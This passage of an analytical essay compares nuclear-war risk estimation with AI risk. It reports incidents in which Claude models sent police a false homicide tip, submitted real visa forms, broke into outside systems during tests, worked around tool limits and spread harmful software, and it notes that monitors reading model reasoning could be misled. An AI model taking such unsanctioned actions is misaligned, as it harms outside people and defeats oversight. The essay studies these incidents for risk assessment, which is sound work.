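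Part of this spread comes from multiplying the estimates for the five steps. Someone who gives each step a 10% chance gets one in 100,000 for all five, while someone who gives each step 1% gets one in ten billion, so a tenfold disagreement at every step becomes a 100,000-fold disagreement about the result. Carnegie adds that some participants struggled with conditional probabilities, and that there is probably no real difference between some of the smallest estimates.

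In discussion, participants stressed how unpredictable escalation is, but their estimates were more confident. Assuming the crisis ended in a strike on a US state, they gave an average chance of 70% to 75% to whichever of the sixteen possible paths they each thought most likely. In every scenario, the group split over at least five different paths. Nuclear specialists and forecasters did not differ systematically in how likely they thought escalation was, so Carnegie could not narrow the range by trusting one profession over the other.

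### Whether to give a number at all

Carnegie still defends forecasting. It argues that the uncertainty comes from real disagreement about how escalation works, and that analysts who refuse to give numbers only hide it. Brookings disagrees, arguing that a person can update their own estimate with new information, but nobody can determine which of two people's estimates is right, so there is no sound way to combine them. Kennedy and Bundy gave very different odds even though they sat in the same meetings in 1962.

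The Brookings objection is strong for the last step toward nuclear war. If the choice of average can change a combined forecast a thousandfold, that choice needs a justification, and there is no record of past nuclear wars to base one on. The objection is weaker for early steps, where forecasters' accuracy can be checked against events, and for extreme claims. For example, a forecaster who had put the risk of nuclear use at 10% a month since the invasion of Ukraine would by now be very hard to believe.

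Brookings prefers to treat nuclear use as a possibility of unknown likelihood and to work on blocking the paths that lead to it. It also accepts relative claims, such as that the danger is greater than it was yesterday. But governments cannot block every path at once, and some measures reduce one danger while increasing another. Antony Blinken, US secretary of state until January 2025, said that concern about a rise in the risk of Russian nuclear use, even from 5% to 15%, had contributed to American reluctance to send Ukraine long-range weapons. Officials could not have made that comparison if they had known only that nuclear use was possible.

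Describing probabilities in words can also mislead. In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff gave the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba a 30% chance of success, but told Kennedy it had "a fair chance". He reportedly took this to mean the odds were good. In a 2018 survey that Williams and colleagues cite, readers took "a real possibility" to mean anything from 20% to 80%.

The best argument for explicit estimates is that policy already depends on unstated ones. Johns Hopkins APL, a US defense research laboratory, points out that the cases for missile defense and for deep cuts in nuclear arsenals both rest on judgments that deterrence is unreliable, and that people usually make such judgments by intuition. Kennedy's advisers were comparing probabilities during the Cuban missile crisis, whether or not they gave figures. The more hawkish advisers favored whatever was most likely to remove the missiles,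 while the doves favored whatever was least likely to lead to nuclear war.

The National Academies was more cautious in a 2023 study that the Department of Defense requested. Its committee concluded that past examples are too rare to provide much direct evidence for empirical estimates, and that different methods suit different purposes. It also warned that leaving out a class of scenario makes the risk look too small. This limitation applies to Carnegie's exercise, where every crisis involved the United States, and to Samotsvety's forecast, which covered only Russia and NATO.

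These objections are good reasons to distrust a single figure quoted to two decimal places, but weaker reasons to avoid figures altogether. Carnegie itself advises intelligence agencies to give leaders the full range of individual estimates along with the consensus, and advises leaders to ask each adviser which path to war seems most likely. If two advisers both estimate 10% but for different reasons, their combined estimate is less certain than their agreement suggests.

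### How much the experts add

Experts have information about present danger that a count of near misses or years without nuclear use leaves out. In the 2024 study, the more worried participants often mentioned current wars, the spread of nuclear weapons, new military technology and the decline of arms control.

The experts' other reasons overlap with the evidence from near misses and decades without use. The less worried participants pointed to the long success of deterrence, which mostly means those same decades. Bunn begins his list of dangerous moments with Cuba and Kennedy's odds of one in three. Scoblic supports his estimate for escalation with General Hyten's remark about a war game, which Hellman also uses. A reader who combines an expert's estimate with one based on near misses may therefore be counting the same evidence twice.

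The studies also share people. Scoblic attended a Carnegie workshop and commented on the questions for the 2024 study. Carnegie's list of participants also includes one of that study's authors and Bruno Tertrais, who judged that none of the famous close calls was very close. The Belfer Center's *Risk of large-scale nuclear war*, a seminar announcement, repeats the 5% and 1% forecasts for 2045, which a reader could easily mistake for a second result.

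Shared evidence limits how much a large panel can help. If *n* experts have errors of similar size, and the correlation between any two experts' errors is *ρ*, their average is only as accurate as that of

n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent experts. With 110 experts and a correlation of 0.5, this comes to about two. Nobody knows the real correlation, but it is unlikely to be small among people who have studied the same few crises.

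Expertise may add very little when predicting the final decision to use a nuclear weapon. Alain Enthoven, then a young RAND economist, told a senior Air Force officer, "General, I've fought just as many nuclear wars as you have."

Someone with no special knowledge could also reach the experts' figure of 0.25% a year. After 81 years without nuclear use, Laplace's rule gives a 1.2% yearly chance of any use. If about one use in five would kill ten million people, the yearly chance of that many deaths is about 0.25%. The superforecasters' 0.05% would require either that only one use in 24 be that deadly or that they started with considerable confidence in deterrence. Their record on short-term political questions is a reason to take that confidence seriously, but it cannot show that they are right about nuclear war.

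## AI near misses and the absence of an AI catastrophe

No AI system has caused a catastrophe comparable to a nuclear war, but AI companies have begun to publish accounts of systems doing things nobody wanted. Anyone estimating the risk from AI therefore has the same two kinds of evidence as for nuclear war: a period without a catastrophe and a list of incidents. That period is far shorter for AI, but the incidents are easier to study.

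An AI catastrophe here means an event in which AI systems cause mass deaths or help people to cause them. An AI near miss is an event that went only part of the way along a path to such a catastrophe. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on two kinds of path. In misuse, a person who wants to build a weapon gets help from an AI, learns the necessary skills, obtains materials, and makes and uses the weapon. In loss of control, an AI system acts outside its instructions, gains access to other systems, escapes correction and causes large-scale harm.

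As with a nuclear incident, we need to know how far an AI incident went along one of these paths and what stopped it. Many AI incidents are not near misses in this sense. For example, a chatbot that gives bad legal advice may hurt the client, but the mistake is not a step toward catastrophe.

### A false tip about a murder

On October 9, 2026, the AI company Anthropic described unintended actions that its Claude models had taken on real websites during tests and internal use. US federal, state and local agencies ran some of the websites. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the actions into four kinds: getting into an outside server, submitting sensitive forms, reaching data that required a token or a fee, and getting around limits on a model's own web tool.

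The best-known case happened on July 18. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, had to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page was about an unsolved murder and had a form for sending tips to the Philadelphia police. The model sent a tip claiming to recall someone who matched the description, although the site gave no description of the killer. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model's instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions".

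The police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them on October 7, 81 days later. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police then found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded. They put the delay in detecting and reporting the tip at two months and called it "unacceptable".

This incident reached only the first step on the path to loss of control. It was a near miss for an ordinary harm rather than a catastrophe, since a false tip could waste investigators' time or throw suspicion on an innocent person.

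The police website's sorting of tips limited the damage. It was independent of Anthropic but meant for junk messages in general, so a better-written tip might have got through. Anthropic's own safeguards did not help, because the instructions had a gap and nobody at the company noticed the tip for weeks. The stakes were also low because police expect some tips to be false. That was luck, since the page had been chosen at random.

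Anthropic says that the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact, probably for reasons that differ from case to case. Cross (2026) reports in *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* that Claude agents sent the State Department 20 visa applications in May and August after practice versions of the site failed to load. The harm was presumably limited because the applications were incomplete, but that doesn't count as a safeguard.

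Outsiders cannot calculate a rate from these cases because Anthropic gave neither the number of incidents nor the number of transcripts it had reviewed, as Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*. Anthropic says its new monitoring tools blocked every case it described, but new tools are likely to do well on cases their makers already know about. The company has also turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that the tools are reliable. This is the stronger safeguard because it works however the model behaves.

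### Rerunning a near miss

Four earlier incidents were more serious. In a September 2026 assessment, Anthropic described how Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Each model had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional target, and its instructions wrongly said that it had no internet access. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner. Isolation from the internet, the most important safeguard, had failed without anyone noticing. One incident took place in January, and Anthropic did not find it until August.

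In another incident, an internal research model inferred that it was working on a replica of the internet. It broke into outsiders' accounts and stopped as soon as it identified them as real. This is weak evidence of control, because when Anthropic restarted the model from various points in the same transcript, it continued the attack in most of the reruns. The company concluded that the stop may have been "a lucky outcome".

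Researchers can recreate the situation in which an AI near miss occurred, run the model through it many times, and count how often the model escalates. This lets them measure part of the escalation probability. Anyone estimating the risk of nuclear war has to guess that probability, because historians cannot rerun the incident with Savitsky and Arkhipov aboard B-59 to count how often the captain calms down.

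Rerunning an incident can show what the model would have done next, but not whether anyone outside would have noticed or how much damage would have followed. A model may also behave differently in a replica. Anthropic rebuilt elements of the most worrying incident, in which a model called Claude Mythos 5 spread harmful software to outside computers. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of the trials, and two newer models misbehaved in about 30%. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the 30% figure to the real world.

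The same assessment gives reason to doubt that AI safeguards are independent. New monitors that can block actions in real time reliably caught the dangerous behavior. But monitors that review a model's written reasoning afterward would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. A single error in the model's reasoning could therefore both cause the harmful action and defeat a check on it, whereas sunlight that caused a false satellite warning during the Cold War could not also cause one on radar.

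### What a few quiet years can rule out

The record without an AI catastrophe excludes very little. Applying the same one-in-twenty test as for nuclear war gives these upper limits:

| Quiet record | Highest annual probability that fits |
|---|---|
| 81 years without nuclear use | 3.6% |
| 4 years since the release of ChatGPT | 53% |
| 2 years of capable AI agents | 78% |
| 6 months of the newest models | 99.8% |

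An agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks on its own, using tools such as a web browser. If the risk of catastrophe from agents were 10% a year, there would be an 81% chance of two years without one. Someone who began 80% confident that the risk was 10% a year, and 20% confident that it was 0.1%, should now be 76% confident in the 10% figure.

Counting uses instead of years seems to give a much more reassuring estimate. For its September assessment, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts, mostly from tests and training, and found no catastrophe in any of them. By the same test, the chance of a catastrophe is at most about one in 160 million per transcript.

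But if the company produced another 481 million transcripts, a risk at that limit would give a 95% chance of at least one catastrophe. The limit per use is tiny only because there have been so many uses, and multiplying it by a similar number of future uses makes it large again. If next year brought as many uses as the past two years combined, the limit for that year would be 95%, not 78%. Nuclear risk estimates don't have this problem because they measure risk per year, and years don't vary in length.

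How common the incidents look also depends on the unit. The first two rows below use the wide scan for the September assessment, and the third uses an earlier scan, which found three of the four incidents. The last row comes from Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), which covers a separate test by the UK government's AI Security Institute. The institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and the usual cybersecurity safeguards were off.

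| What counts as one opportunity | Runs with an incident | Opportunities | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any transcript in the widest scan | 7 | 481 million | 1 in 69 million |
| A transcript flagged in the first stage of that scan | 7 | 9.2 million | 1 in 1.3 million |
| A cybersecurity test with possible internet access | 6 | 141,000 | 1 in 23,500 |
| A run of the UK institute's test | 9 | 43 | 1 in 5 |

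The last row counts any unsanctioned action that affected real people or organizations, which is a lower bar than in the other rows. Even so, one company's models can appear to misbehave almost never or about a fifth of the time, depending on the denominator. None of these rates is wrong, but some denominators are more useful than others. A person who asks a chatbot for a recipe gives it no opportunity to break into anything, so including such conversations lowers the rate without making the model safer. The most useful denominator is the number of occasions on which a first mistake could have led to a second.

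Separate uses of a model are not independent trials either, because its millions of copies share the same flaws. A flaw that appears only in a rare situation will be absent from nearly all their transcripts until that situation arises. Counting flights was reasonable for the Concorde because every flight exposed the tires to roughly the same runway hazards.

Each stronger model also makes past experience less informative. If older models caused no catastrophe because they were incapable of it, their record is no evidence about a model that is capable. Suppose the value of past experience halves every six months. The latest six months then count in full, the six months before them count as three months, and so on. The total never exceeds one year, so the upper limit never falls below 95%, however many years pass without a catastrophe.

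That rate of decay is only an illustration, and some experience carries over. Companies keep the monitoring tools and test environments they improved after earlier incidents, and newer models may behave better, as the fall from 80% to 30% suggests. But Anthropic concedes that its pre-release testing did not reveal misalignment as severe as it later found in Mythos 5. A period without serious problems before a model's release is therefore weak evidence about what happens afterward.

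### Testing one step of a chain

Estimating the risk of catastrophe from near misses requires evidence about the steps that would turn an incident into a catastrophe. For AI, some of that evidence can come from experiments. Publishing more AI incidents would not by itself improve the estimate much, just as lengthening the list of nuclear close calls did not.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested one step on the misuse path, in which a novice learns to do difficult laboratory work. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience five tasks that together model the production of a virus. The tasks used harmless stand-ins. For eight weeks, half the participants could use the internet and the best AI models of mid-2025, with safety filters off. The other half had only the internet.

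Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Before the trial, a panel of subject experts and superforecasters had predicted 27% with AI and 12% without it. The panel overestimated both how often novices would succeed and how much AI would help them. This is a reason for caution about forecasts of steps that nobody has tested.

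The result is still not very reassuring. So few people finished that Hong and colleagues had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. People with AI also got further on average, and more of them completed 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Combining the data from all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI models they tested are now more than a year old, and Hong and colleagues caution against treating their results as a worst case.

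Small effects can also multiply across the steps of an attack. If AI made each of four steps 1.4 times as likely to succeed, the whole attack would become nearly four times as likely to succeed. Jackson and colleagues think AI abilities are probably highly correlated across steps, since a model that helps with one part of an attack is likely to help with others. Researchers can use a trial of one step to correct one number in the calculation, but they would need similar trials of the other steps to know the total effect.

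### Borrowing from nuclear power

Researchers have started to build the AI equivalent of Barrett's fault tree using probabilistic risk assessment, which breaks an accident into steps and estimates the probability of each. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) traces the method's rise from the Apollo space program to its later use in nuclear power and other industries. The first large study of this kind for reactors appeared in 1975, before any major accident at a commercial plant.

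Reactor engineers could list most of the ways a pump or valve might fail, but as Jackson and colleagues explain, nobody can make such a list for an AI system that handles almost any task. Anna Katariina Wisakanto and colleagues therefore have assessors search systematically through a system's abilities, its knowledge, what it has access to and the areas of life it could affect. This produces a set of risk bands instead of an exact probability.

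In 2025, Malcolm Murray and colleagues proposed a method closer to Barrett's. They multiply the frequency of a first event by the chance that the rest of the chain follows and by the size of the harm, and ask experts to turn AI test scores into probabilities. This has the same weakness as the nuclear models, since the later steps still depend on judgment. Some versions replace the experts with AI models, which Jackson and colleagues warn is circular because the systems being assessed help produce their own risk estimates.

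The 22 experts at the workshop that Jackson's group organized were also concerned that existing models cover only some of the routes to catastrophe, so the totals may be lower bounds. No one can check the models against past catastrophes, because there have been none, and near misses are "not well documented". One partial remedy is to test a model's components separately, as Hellman suggested engineers could have done with the Concorde's punctured fuel tanks.

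When researchers on AI safety regulation compare AI to nuclear technology, they usually mean power plants, not weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes how they borrow from the nuclear industry's risk management, liability rules and incident reporting. The comparison is sensible for companies testing their own products, because they can inspect the parts and change the design. It fits less well where people use AI to attack one another, because attackers, unlike faulty equipment, look for whatever the safeguards missed.

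### What companies have to report

Other dangerous industries have rules for reporting near misses. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) notes that US nuclear regulators require reports of many events that could precede large-scale harm, even if the events did not come close to causing it. Under US rules for biological research, a spill can count as an incident even if nobody was likely to fall ill. There is no settled definition of an AI incident. According to *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026), the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, found that laws and databases differ on whether they include near misses.

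The European Union's AI Act requires companies with the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents. It defines these by their results, such as a death, serious damage to health or property, or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A near miss usually has no such result, so companies do not have to report it. Companies that sign the Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act are also expected to report any related pattern of near misses, but only as part of a report on a serious incident.

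California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident. Most categories of incident require death, injury or catastrophic harm, but one requires no harm. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Jackson and colleagues give the law's threshold for a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. They add that New York's RAISE Act also mandates reporting of critical safety incidents.

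The false murder tip appears to fall outside both the European and the Californian reporting duties. The four more serious incidents probably fall outside California's, since they injured nobody and Anthropic found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done. It is less clear whether they did serious harm to property as the European rules define it. Much of what the public knows about AI near misses therefore comes from companies that chose to publish. A company that publishes nothing may look safer than one that investigates thoroughly.

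Cross reports that after the October disclosures, a White House task force told AI companies to immediately disclose unauthorized behavior by their agents and called this "not optional". Congress has not passed a law requiring such disclosure.

A federal law could do more to expose near misses. For example, it could place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they might see incidents the companies had not reported. It could also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against outsiders. Liability gives companies a reason to prevent such actions, but also a reason not to look for them. Aviation addresses this problem by investigating near misses under a no-blame principle, according to *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*.

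### Where the nuclear comparison fails

The evidence about AI is in some ways more worrying than the evidence about nuclear war. On almost every path to nuclear war, a person must decide to fire, and American officers dismissed about a thousand possible warnings in seven years. An AI agent can act before anyone checks what it is doing. In the four serious incidents, the model actively worked for roughly 10 to 34 hours per run, and no person stepped in between its actions. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, while a very large number of companies and individuals can run AI agents.

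A false alarm also comes with no explanation. Officers recognized the June 1980 alarm as false partly because the numbers it displayed were random and made no sense. An AI model gives reasons for what it is doing, and those reasons can be persuasive even when they are wrong. Officers also learned over decades which errors their radars tended to make, whereas AI companies replace their models within months, which leaves little time to learn each model's errors.

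In other ways, AI risk is easier to study and reduce than nuclear risk. Researchers have complete transcripts of AI near misses, while historians of the B-59 incident rely on conflicting accounts from a few men who recalled it in old age. Anthropic could disconnect its tests from the internet without anyone else's agreement, but no nuclear-armed state can remove the danger of another's missiles by itself. AI failures also vary in severity, so a company can learn from a false tip or a deleted record long before anyone dies, whereas there has been no small nuclear war between nuclear-armed states to learn from.

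Nuclear and AI near misses differ most in the last step before catastrophe. People agree that nuclear weapons can kill hundreds of millions of people, but dispute how likely leaders are to use them. With AI, people also dispute whether the path leads to a catastrophe at all. Some of the imagined chains may contain a step that no AI system could complete, so even thousands of incidents at the start would imply no risk from those chains. Other chains may be missing from the list because nobody has thought of them.

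### Warnings or ordinary faults

Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer training AI models from human feedback, has long warned that AI systems could take control away from people. One of his concerns is that training rewards models for getting high scores rather than for helping people, so they may learn to game the grading.

The October incidents fit the first part of this argument fairly well. Anthropic, quoted in Fortune, described most of them as "persistence", in which a model that cannot complete a task works around a restriction instead of stopping. One would expect this from training that rewards finished tasks and seldom rewards giving up. The absence of a catastrophe so far does not refute Christiano either. If the risk were 30% over three years, or about 11% a year, the chance of two years without a catastrophe would still have been 79%. The record of today's models is also weak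 evidence about stronger ones.

The later steps have much less support. In the four serious incidents, Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between models and no attempts to evade oversight. Pessimists may be right that these would appear only in more capable models, but in that case today's incidents cannot confirm their prediction.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect people to keep control of AI by fairly familiar means, such as audits, monitoring, fail-safes and limits on what a system can access. They also expect organizations to require that a system perform reliably in minor tasks before using it for important ones. In a 2024 essay, they rejected numerical estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI as too unreliable to guide policy, partly because there is no class of similar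 past events from which to calculate a rate.

The incidents also support them. The causes included a wrongly connected network and a gap in written instructions, which have remedies familiar to engineers. Anthropic believes the four serious incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended.

But Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends on organizations using ordinary safeguards, and here a leading AI company failed to notice for months that one was missing. The monitors that accepted a model's false reasoning are a harder problem, because adding more checks of the same kind would not help much. I think the incidents so far are good evidence that the early safeguards are weak and that companies can repair many of them, but they provide little evidence about whether the repairs will keep up.

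Whether the number of harmful actions by AI agents rises or falls depends partly on how quickly people give the agents more to do. In the replicas of the Mythos 5 incident, newer models misbehaved a little over a third as often as Mythos 5. If the same improvement held in real use, but companies ran three times as many agents in similar situations, the number of harmful actions would rise slightly.
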